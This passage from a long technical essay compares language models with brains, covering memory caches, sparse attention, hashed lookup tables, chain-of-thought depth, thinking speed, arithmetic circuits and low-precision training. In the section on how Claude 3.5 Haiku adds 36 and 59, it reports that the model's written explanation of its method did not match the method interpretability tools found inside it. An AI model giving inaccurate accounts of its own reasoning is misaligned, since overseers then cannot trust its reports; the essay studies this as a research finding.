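| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.9 gigabytes |

The last figure comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and leaves out a separate small cache for the most recent tokens. The model stores one short list where older designs stored many keys and values, merges neighbouring tokens into a single entry, shares entries between layers and uses 4-bit numbers. Together, these changes make the stored data per token 437 times smaller than in DeepSeek's first model. The limits of a separate memory have clearly driven this design.

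A cache normally disappears once the model no longer needs it. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes keeping the caches of old conversations as a personal assistant's long-term memory. Its figures imply that a year's use, about 10 million tokens, would take roughly 1.3 terabytes for a model that needs 131,072 bytes per token. The plain text of the same conversations would take about 40 megabytes.

### Searching documents by resemblance

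Because text takes up much less space, most systems save it and search it later. A separate network turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the question, and a program looks for the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This is another form of content-addressable memory, and it works for any amount of text.

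Comparing the question with every passage is slow when there are many passages, so search programs usually approximate. A program might sort a million passages into 1,000 groups of 1,000, each with an average list to represent it. It compares the question with the 1,000 averages, opens the ten closest groups and checks the 10,000 passages inside, making 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. If the best passage is in the eleventh-closest group, the program misses it, which is the failure Yudkowsky expected from fuzzy hashing.

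Search also helps when the text would fit in the context. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) reports that models given whole texts of 32,000 tokens or more lost over half their accuracy on average, even with carefully worded instructions. Accuracy still fell, but more slowly, when a search program selected the passages.

### Approximate search inside the model

Researchers have also used approximate search within attention itself. *Reformer* (2020) came remarkably close to Yudkowsky's fuzzy hashing, with a method called locality-sensitive hashing.

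Reformer rotates each token's list of numbers in a random direction, then assigns the token to a bucket based on which number is now furthest from zero and whether that number is positive or negative. If the rotated list is (0.2, −0.9, 0.4), the token goes in the bucket for "second number, negative". Similar lists usually end up in the same bucket, and a token attends only to others in its bucket. According to *Efficient Transformers* (2020), the memory needed grows with n log n for a text of n tokens. The table of all pairwise matches grows with n². For 65,536 tokens, n² is 4,096 times larger than n log n.

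Reformer did not displace full attention. Five years later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* still described it as the standard in open models, and introduced a different shortcut called DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small "indexer" gives every earlier token a rough score, using short lists of 8-bit numbers. The model then applies ordinary attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1 in 64 for a text of 131,072 tokens.

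DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the full attention of an existing model, and then trained the indexer and the model together on 944 billion tokens. The company reports no substantial loss of quality. On one independent test of reasoning over long texts, the new model scored four points higher than its predecessor.

This method still compares the current token with every earlier token, but more crudely. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the indexer's scan takes up a significant share of the computation on long texts. If scoring a token takes a tenth as much computation as attending to it, the scan accounts for 86 per cent of the total at 131,072 tokens.

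DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash therefore also narrows the search. In the second half of the network, the first layer to search scans everything and picks a pool of candidates, for example 16,384 positions. Later layers search only that pool. Together with the other reductions in computation, this means that making the context 256 times longer increases the arithmetic per token by only a quarter. The risk is that later layers can't find anything the first one left out.

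### Engram, a lookup table for familiar phrases

The clearest return of hashing is Engram, which Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University designed for the weights' side of memory. They thought it wasteful for a model to spend six layers assembling "Diana, Princess of Wales" every time, when a table could supply the result. For each token, Engram works as follows:

1. It removes trivial differences, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
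2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, here "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. It puts each phrase through eight hash functions. Each gives a row number in its own table, and each row holds a short list of numbers learned in training.
4. It joins the 16 lists and compares the result with what the model has computed about the token so far, much as attention compares a query with a key. The comparison gives a number between 0 and 1.
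5. It multiplies the retrieved information by that number and adds it to the token's own list.

There are about a million billion possible three-token phrases, so many phrases have to share each row. Several hash functions are necessary because two phrases that collide in one table are unlikely to collide in the other seven. The comparison in step 4 suppresses whatever doesn't fit the context. Cheng and colleagues found that it let the most through at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

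Engram uses ordinary rather than fuzzy hashing, so "Prince of Wales" and "Princess of Wales" get unrelated rows. It handles wording that recurs exactly, while attention and the rest of the network handle wording that is merely similar.

To test it, the team trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each had 26.7 billion weights and used 3.8 billion of them per token. The team gave one model fewer experts and used the 5.7 billion weights this freed for the tables.

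| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA, factual questions | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval, writing programs | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Finding several planted facts in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

Engram's memory helped more with reasoning than with trivia, which is odd for a memory. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the tables do routine work the early layers would otherwise do, leaving more of the network free for harder problems. As evidence, they found that what the Engram model had computed by layer 5 most resembled what the other model had computed by about layer 12.

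Switching off the tables in the finished model cut its TriviaQA score to 29 per cent of normal, but its score on a reading test only fell to 93 per cent. The model had learned to rely on the tables for facts. Ordinary weights can hold most of the same facts, since the model without Engram did almost as well on trivia.

The tables also suit the hardware. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can request the rows early and fetch them while the accelerator works on the preceding layer. The tables can therefore be stored in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper than the accelerator's. A model with 8 billion weights ran only 2.8 per cent slower with a table of 100 billion weights stored there.

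DeepSeek has since built 196 billion weights of such tables into V4.1-Flash. The dimensions it gives imply that each token needs about 12 kilobytes of the tables' 196 gigabytes. These tables suit the long memory delays that Yudkowsky pointed out better than any other memory in current models.

### Do models miss obvious associations?

Yudkowsky predicted that a digital mind would miss associations that people find obvious. Language models can now find exact wording easily. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce a function from a long stretch of program code, and the best ones did so over 95 per cent of the time, wherever the function appeared. They were much worse at working out what the code did, and how well they did this depended heavily on where the code appeared.

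Models without a full cache are worse at recalling earlier text. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) examined the tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the text, which made up about 1.7 per cent of the total. For these tokens, four designs with a fixed-size memory typically gave the right token a probability 11 to 20 per cent lower than full attention did.

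Cutting back the search far enough has a similar effect. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures faster search methods by their "recall", the fraction of the entries chosen by a complete scan that they also find. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that reducing DeepSeek-V3.2's indexing to a quarter of the original caused no loss clearly distinguishable from chance on any of three long-text tests. Reducing it to a thirty-second lowered the score on the hardest test by 30 points, though extra training cut the loss to 5. Yudkowsky was therefore right about what a sparse search does, but designers can choose how sparse to make it.

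Models that compare everything still miss things, which his argument does not explain. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two small models on problems buried in long texts. Even when a model could repeat all the relevant evidence, it often failed a problem it could solve in a short text. Newer models train on much longer texts, so the size of the effect has probably changed.

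*MWE-ECL* (2026) tested for a subtler failure, in which a model misreads a familiar expression whose meaning depends on something much earlier in the text. If a story begins on a farm where a man keeps tripping over a pail, "he kicked the bucket" 50 pages later may mean that his foot hit the pail. Models could often recover the earlier scene when asked about it directly, but still choose the usual meaning. The paper also notes that information is harder to find when the question and the passage share few words.

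In such cases the hardware has already compared the cue with the right memory. The match was too weak, or the habit stored in the weights was too strong. Both depend on what the model learned, so a chip with memory spread throughout it would make the same mistake. People make it too, and none of these tests included human readers, so they can't show that digital minds are worse at association than brains.

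## Reasoning in long chains of steps

Yudkowsky expected a digital mind to make up for the associations it missed by reasoning in long chains, since its hardware can take billions of steps a second. But a transformer can do little of this in a single pass. To produce one token, it sends its numbers once through a fixed stack of layers, however many steps the question needs. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, each with several operations in a row, so a pass has a serial depth of a few hundred operations.

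### The hundred-step constraint

In *The Architecture of Mind*, the psychologist David Rumelhart described a very similar limit on brains. Like Luo and Yudkowsky, he reasoned from the slowness of neurons. He concluded that anything a person does in about a second, such as perceiving something, retrieving a memory or understanding a sentence, can involve only a hundred or so steps in sequence. This is the "100-step program" constraint, which he credited to Feldman (1985). It rules out a theory in which people recognise a spoken word by checking 50,000 known words one after another, but allows one in which they check all the words at once.

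A transformer's single pass is more like a second of human thought than like a conventional program, because both are limited to a short chain of sequential steps. The brain has this limit because its parts are slow, whereas designers chose it for the transformer so that chips could train the model in parallel.

### Tracking a ball under cups

A simple puzzle illustrates the limits of a fixed depth. A ball is under the second of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 1. The ball moves to position 5, stays there during the second swap, then moves to 4 and finally to 1. Tracking the ball this way takes one step per swap.

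A parallel machine can do better, because any two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one. It can merge moves in pairs, as a chip does with Mamba's updates, and finish 1,024 of them in 10 rounds. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of moves, while a network's number of layers is fixed. A fixed network could solve the puzzle at every length only if some cleverer method needed the same number of rounds for a thousand moves as for a billion.

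Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates, which may include gates that take a majority vote. NC¹ is a class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairing method. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a fixed-depth solution to it would give a fixed-depth solution to all the others. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

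The argument needs that unproved assumption only for idealised transformers whose numerical precision increases with the length of the text. On real chips, numbers have a fixed number of bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth with such numbers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that the cup puzzle lies outside AC⁰.

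These results concern puzzles of every possible length, so we can conclude little from them about short ones. If each of 64 layers did one round of pairing, a transformer could in principle handle 2⁶⁴ moves, far more than any text contains. When a model fails on 50 moves, it's more likely because it didn't learn the pairing method in training.

### Why writing the steps down helps

A chain of thought avoids the problem. If the model writes "5, 5, 4, 1" as it goes, each token depends only on the last position and the next swap, which even a very shallow network can compute.

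Writing out steps matters even though the model keeps a cache of what it computed for earlier tokens, because cached results can only move up the stack of layers. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for an earlier token, but layer 1 can't use what layer 64 computed. A written token takes a finished result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, where another full pass can start from it.

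Li and colleagues proved that a transformer writing a chain of T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates, however deep. In their proof, each token is the output of one logic gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the text so far, a small network computes the output, and the model writes it down. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, though they may differ for each length of problem. It doesn't show that training would find them.

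Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds real power on sequential problems. Li and colleagues explain why a short chain adds little. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, so a parallel machine could try them all at once and keep the consistent one. A thousand such tokens can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, which is far too many to try.

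### When longer chains help

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch on randomly generated problems. On the five-cup puzzle, models without a chain of thought mostly stayed at about 20 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing among five positions. Models that wrote out the intermediate positions solved it well.

To check whether the chain helped only by giving the models more correct answers to learn from, the team trained other models to name the ball's position after each move without ever reading their own answers back. These models got the same information in training but did worse than the models that used a chain on every problem that theorists consider hard to do in parallel. They had less trouble adding up numbers and giving the remainder after division by 7, where a network can add all the numbers at once.

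For full-sized language models, the best comparison is between one long chain and several short ones. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) reports results from Aggarwal and Welleck, who compared one long chain with a majority vote among short chains, using the same total number of tokens. The long chain was consistently more accurate, on tests ranging from standard mathematics problems to olympiad questions. On a test of PhD-level science, Muennighoff and colleagues found that longer chains kept raising accuracy until they reached the limit of the model's context, while the accuracy of voting levelled off. One would expect these results if the steps depend on each other, because each of four 1,000-token chains gets only a quarter of the way through a 4,000-token solution.

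Still, a long chain also gives a model room to find and correct mistakes, so its advantage doesn't prove that these problems have thousands of dependent steps. Comparing chains by token count also favours long ones, because an accelerator can write many short chains at once. On the Rubin chip and the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example, 208 chains of 1,000 tokens would take about 10 seconds, ignoring their caches, while one chain of 208,000 tokens would take 36 minutes.

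A longer output is not enough by itself to improve a model's answers. Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots before answering, one for each token it needed to solve the problem, and it did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots took up as much space as reasoning but carried no intermediate results back to the first layer.

Errors also limit how long a chain can usefully be. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 1,000 steps has no errors only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent, it has none 90 per cent of the time. Writing the steps as tokens removes one source of error. Each token is one of a fixed set of symbols, so small inaccuracies in the model's internal numbers disappear as long as it picks the right symbol. Sarpeshkar's restoring circuits did the same for analog signals. But once the model has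 written a wrong token, every later step can build on it.

Many steps can add almost no serial depth. A diffusion model, the usual design for generating images, starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time. Liu and colleagues proved that if its network has a fixed depth, the model stays within TC⁰ no matter how many rounds it spends removing noise from a single answer. The proof assumes that the network has learned its task well and that the size of the answer doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Practical results are consistent with this. Image quality stops improving after about 300 rounds, and one diffusion model for language did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

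### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues generalised from such results to a "serial scaling hypothesis": progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems move, requires more computation in sequence, not just more in parallel. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total work. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles but not the hard one, because each of its blanks depends on the others.

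They call a problem parallel if circuits of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the length of its input. For a million inputs, the logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400, so a depth of 400 might be acceptable where a depth of a million would not. They call any other problem "inherently serial". Li and colleagues call the cup puzzle inherently serial, but it is parallel by this definition because the pairing method solves it in few rounds.

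A better example of a serial problem is working out the output of a large circuit of logic gates. Pairing works for cups because any number of moves amounts to one of only 120 arrangements. Half a circuit can't be summarised so briefly. If 100 wires lead into the second half, a processor starting there early would have to prepare for 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Theorists widely believe that no fast parallel method exists for this problem, but that too is unproved.

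The experiments that Liu and colleagues cite are suggestive. In one, a network with 8 layers of 256 units learned to control a simulated humanoid body better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network had roughly 100 times as many weights. Their other example, the board game Hex, is weaker evidence. Programs play it better when they search more positions, but a machine can search different branches at the same time.

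The researchers also state the hypothesis's main limits. A problem can be serial in the worst case even though nearly all the examples people meet have parallel shortcuts, and a parallel method may find a good enough approximate answer. These limits matter most for their claim about mathematics questions. They compare a school problem to a circuit, because later sums use earlier results. But a typical school problem has only a handful of sums, well within the depth of a single pass. The theory applies when the number of dependent steps can grow without limit, and nobody has measured how many such steps ordinary reasoning needs.

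### Repeating layers instead of writing

A model can also gain depth without writing anything, by running some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If a 64-layer model runs its middle 32 layers four times, each token passes through 160 layers, with no extra weights. Liu and colleagues list repeated layers, along with older recurrent networks, among the designs that can solve serial problems, provided the number of repetitions can grow with the size of the problem.

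The repeated layers can pass on far more information than text can. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the list of numbers passed between layers holds thousands of values. However, people can't read the intermediate steps, and networks with many repetitions are harder to train because the signals that adjust the weights become erratic as they travel back through the repetitions.

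Current chips also run long chains of dependent steps inefficiently. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes serial models as close to the worst case for current hardware, since they do little arithmetic at each step and wait on memory. Mamba and similar recurrent designs avoid this problem because their updates can be merged in pairs, which allows them to be computed in parallel. Liu and colleagues put these designs in the same class as ordinary transformers for that reason. A model that a chip can run entirely in parallel can't also carry out a long sequence of dependent steps.

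### Clock speed and speed of thought

A language model doesn't think millions of times faster than a person, even though a chip's clock ticks millions of times faster than a neuron fires. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post about NVIDIA's older A100 chip, explains why. The chip's clock runs at 1.41 billion ticks a second, but even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,300 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model needs at least 200 of these in a row for each token, so each token takes at least 20 milliseconds and the model produces at most about 50 tokens a second.

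The newer Rubin chip is faster, but not by much for a single user. At 96 tokens a second, the most it could manage in the earlier example, each token takes about 10.4 milliseconds, or roughly 21 million ticks. With 100 layers, that is a tenth of a millisecond per layer. A neuron's step takes 1 to 5 milliseconds, so the chip's lead falls from millions to somewhere between 10 and 50 times. (A layer also does more than one neuron can in a step, so the comparison is rough.)

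How much faster digital systems are than brains depends heavily on the task. In the discussion below the post, its author estimates that a model writes about 20 times as fast as a person, but that computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least 10 billion times as fast. A program that works directly on exact numbers keeps much more of the advantage of a faster clock than a model that moves billions of weights for each token.

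Different hardware could recover some of the loss. An engineer who works on AI chips replied that a machine with a separate multiplier for every weight could run a network about a million times as fast as a brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, the machine would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an NVIDIA H100 chip. The post's author called this quite speculative and noted that later layers would still have to wait for earlier ones.

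### Ten bits a second

Human deliberation is also slow and follows one line of thought at a time. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how much information, in bits, passes through a person doing a task. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A Rubik's cube, for example, has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so taking in its state requires 65 bits.

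| Task | Information and time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

A character of English carries only about one bit because the surrounding text makes it easy to predict. The figures are all close to 10 bits a second, even though all but the typing figure come from record or near-record performances. The light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10. Zheng and Meister could not explain why a brain with billions of neurons achieves no more than one neuron's rate.

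The figure depends on what researchers count. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a comparison of human and animal communication, speech carries about 39 bits a second when researchers count sounds, but about 13 when they count words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes the estimate of 10 bits a second as contested and puts the serial stage of human thought at tens of bits a second.

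A more basic objection is that the measure leaves out most of what the brain does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, so hitting the right key a little harder adds nothing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, the ones that matter for deliberation.

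A language model is faster by the same measure, but not enormously. A model that generates 96 tokens a second produces about 384 bits a second, assuming about four characters per token and one bit per character. This is about 40 times Zheng and Meister's figure for people. Both systems process far more information internally than they output.

The evidence that people think in sequence is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. When two tasks compete, people consistently have to delay the second. At a noisy party, they can follow any one conversation but not all of them. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, though a player who could explore them all at once would have a huge advantage. These limits support Yudkowsky's view, which Houston disputed, that the overall flow of thought is serial.

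Brains are highly parallel and slow, yet they reason in sequence, so long chains of thought can't be unique to fast digital hardware. Zheng and Meister suggest an evolutionary reason for this sequential reasoning. The first nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal can be in only one place and make one movement at a time. Abstract thought may have inherited that limit. The idea is speculative and doesn't explain how the brain enforces the limit.

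With chains of thought, language models divide up the work more like people do. Fast parallel recall handles each step, and a narrow sequence of symbols connects it to the next. Yudkowsky expected long chains to compensate for weak parallel recall, but current models have strong recall and use long chains as well.

A model reasoning in a long chain of steps most resembles a person working with pencil and paper, because the written steps stay available. At 96 tokens a second, a model could write about 350,000 tokens in an hour and attend to any of them later, if its context were long enough. Batching also lets it follow hundreds of separate lines of reasoning at once, which a chess grandmaster can't do, though something still has to compare and combine them.

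## Exact and approximate computation in language models

Many steps in a long chain of written reasoning are sums, and an error in any of them can make the result wrong. A chip can add two numbers exactly in a few billionths of a second, but a language model cannot directly pass it a sum from the text. The characters "36+59" reach the network as tokens, and the network must add the numbers using the same weights it uses to recall capitals and finish sentences. The accuracy of the prediction that a digital mind will combine exact and probabilistic parts can therefore depend on whether it is applied to the network, the arithmetic that runs it, or the programs around it.

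### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=". They found two pathways working in parallel.

One pathway makes a rough estimate. Some parts of the network respond to a number near 36 and others to a number near 60, and together they indicate a sum near 92. The other pathway uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The two results combine later in the network. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95.

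The estimate can be wrong by almost 5 without changing the answer, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. That allows an error of about 5 per cent for a sum near 95, but only half a per cent for a sum near 1,000. For the larger sum, the estimate would have to be ten times as precise, or the exact pathway would have to supply two digits instead of one. The method also avoids carrying, which forces people using the school method to add the ones before the tens.

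The step from "6 and 9" to "5" works like a memorised addition table. The network needs this step because of how its units work. Each unit adds up one contribution from each input and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a unit becomes active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which make 5. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of their totals must also pass the threshold, and the unit will also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. No single unit can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly, so the model first needs units for particular combinations of digits.

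### Testing the pathways

Researchers can't identify these pathways by inspecting individual units, because a single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the small networks that process each token. It has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once, and many of them have a recognisable meaning. To interpret the addition features, the team plotted their activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then mapped which features strengthened or weakened others as the model computed the answer.

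The map describes the substitute model, so the team tested it by intervening in the real one. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise have produced 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The tests therefore support the outline of the explanation more than its details.

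More convincing evidence came from text that contained no written sum. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

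When the model was asked how it got 95, it wrote wrongly that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The map for that exchange showed the same two pathways as before. A model learns to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but it learns to do them through backpropagation, and nothing in training makes the explanation match the method.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to the relevant numbers.

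### Numbers as angles

Work on other models gives some independent support. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights on the same 10,000 sums. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent. All three represented a number *a* by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every T numbers:

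a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The line represents size and the circles represent remainders. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle for 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

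An angle is a continuous quantity, so this is a form of analog arithmetic. It produces exact answers because the final output must be a whole number. On the circle for 10, the angle can be wrong by up to 18 degrees before a different digit becomes the nearest. On the circle for 100, the limit is 1.8 degrees. Combining circles gives a precise result from fairly imprecise angles, much as Sarpeshkar's designs split one precise number across several imprecise wires.

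To check that the models use this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's internal numbers for one input with values from the formula. In GPT-J, restoring the original numbers raised the right answer's score by 8.34 points. Using the formula's nine values raised it by 7.21 points, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. But the formula did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

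### A collection of rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less orderly process in four models, including the same GPT-J and Pythia. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to do arithmetic well. Most of these units each respond to a simple pattern in the problem or its answer. For 226 − 68, for example, one unit responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and another might respond because the first number is even. Each unit slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and 158 gets the highest total.

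Switching off all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Several rules support each answer, so accuracy did not collapse. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the right answer slightly less total support.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a proper algorithm nor memorised answers, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a definite algorithm. The two accounts disagree about how orderly the process is, but in both, the models use rough information about size and exact information about remainders. Both accounts concern models that store numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, so a model that processes each digit separately might add differently.

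Models' mistakes are typical of an analog process. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier work in which errors in long sums, such as those with ten-digit numbers, tended to be off by one because noise pushed an internal signal for the carry across the boundary between two digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that many errors occur between a model's representations of neighbouring digits. A faulty digital adder's errors would not cluster near the right answer in this way, since it could get the highest binary digit wrong as easily as the lowest.

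### Exact and approximate number in people

People also seem to process rough quantities and exact numbers differently. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, tested 104 people who had had a stroke in the left half of the brain. To test approximate numeracy, they showed participants two clouds of dots for three-quarters of a second and asked which had more. The exact tasks included writing down spoken numbers and choosing the answers to short sums.

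Participants with more severe aphasia, a loss of language, did worse on the exact tasks. The brain damage linked to poor performance overlapped considerably with language areas. Performance on dot comparison was not significantly related to aphasia. This makes sense if the ability to estimate number is older than language. Babies and animals can compare quantities, and so can people whose languages have no exact number words.

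Brain imaging only partly supports the idea that exact arithmetic depends on language. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes studies by Dehaene and colleagues in which approximation and exact calculation activated different sets of brain areas. But *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* found no link between exact sums and language processing when the numbers had several digits. This may be because people recall the answer to 6 + 9 in words but have to calculate 36 + 59.

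Adding on paper is only loosely similar to how Haiku adds. Someone adding on paper can use an estimate to catch mistakes but doesn't need one to get the answer. Haiku does need one, because its last-digit pathway can't produce an answer without the tens from the estimate.

### Why training adds more precisely than it multiplies

The chip does not cause the roughness of Haiku's estimate, because its circuits are exact to the last bit of whatever format they use. Engineers do make that format coarser in carefully chosen places to save time and memory. Most of the computation in training consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Engineers often store the numbers they multiply in 16, 8 or even 4 bits but keep the running total in 32.

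Lowering precision reduces the work of multiplication more than the work of addition. Multiplying two 8-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two 4-digit numbers takes 16. Halving the number of digits therefore removes three-quarters of the work of multiplying but only half the work of adding. Roughly the same is true of circuits.

Low precision also causes larger errors in a running total. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits. If a program starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 1 in this format, the total stops at 256, because the next number the format can represent is 258 and the chip rounds 257 back down. After 4,096 additions, the total is still 256, whereas a 32-bit total would be exactly 4,096.

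Errors in the products are less harmful because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. If a chip adds 4,096 equal products, each with a random error of about 3 per cent, the error of the sum is only about 0.05 per cent, by the square-root rule for averaging. The errors cancel less when the products have mixed signs, but they still don't make the total get stuck.

### Rounding at random

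The weights can get stuck in the same way, because each training step changes them only slightly. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can represent is 1.0078125. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1.001, which the chip rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 2, but ordinary rounding leaves it at 1.

Random rounding (usually called stochastic rounding) fixes this on average. A number between two representable values goes up or down by chance, and the closer it is to one of them, the more likely it is to go there. The chance of rounding up is the distance from the lower value divided by the gap between the two:

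0.001 / 0.0078125 = 0.128

The weight therefore goes up to 1.0078125 with a probability of 12.8 per cent and otherwise stays at 1, so its expected value is exactly 1.001. After a thousand updates the weight will be close to 2, typically within about 0.08.

Ordinary rounding repeats the same error at every update, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of updates. Random errors grow only with the square root of that number, as von Neumann pointed out for long calculations. He may also have been one of the first to propose the remedy, stochastic rounding, which *Direct Quantized Training of Language Models with Stochastic Rounding* (2024) traces to a 1947 paper by von Neumann and Goldstine.

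*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that random rounding brought models with bfloat16 weights close to the performance of those with 32-bit weights, even when each update used very little text. In *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025) used random rounding to train models of up to 6.7 billion weights. Compared with models trained with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, theirs predicted text better, used 30 per cent less memory and trained up to 1.54 times as fast.

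### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Engineers have since reduced the precision of the multiplications much further. By 2025, 8-bit training was established enough that researchers judged 4-bit training against it. The results below are for NVFP4, a 4-bit format that NVIDIA's recent chips support. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Source | Weights | Training tokens | Layers kept at higher precision | Result |
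|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) | 12 billion | 10 trillion | some | loss and test accuracy close to 8-bit training |
| Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | the last 15% | loss less than 1.2% above 16-bit training |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | the last 15% | loss less than 0.81% above 16-bit training |
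| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | about 300 billion | none | training failed |

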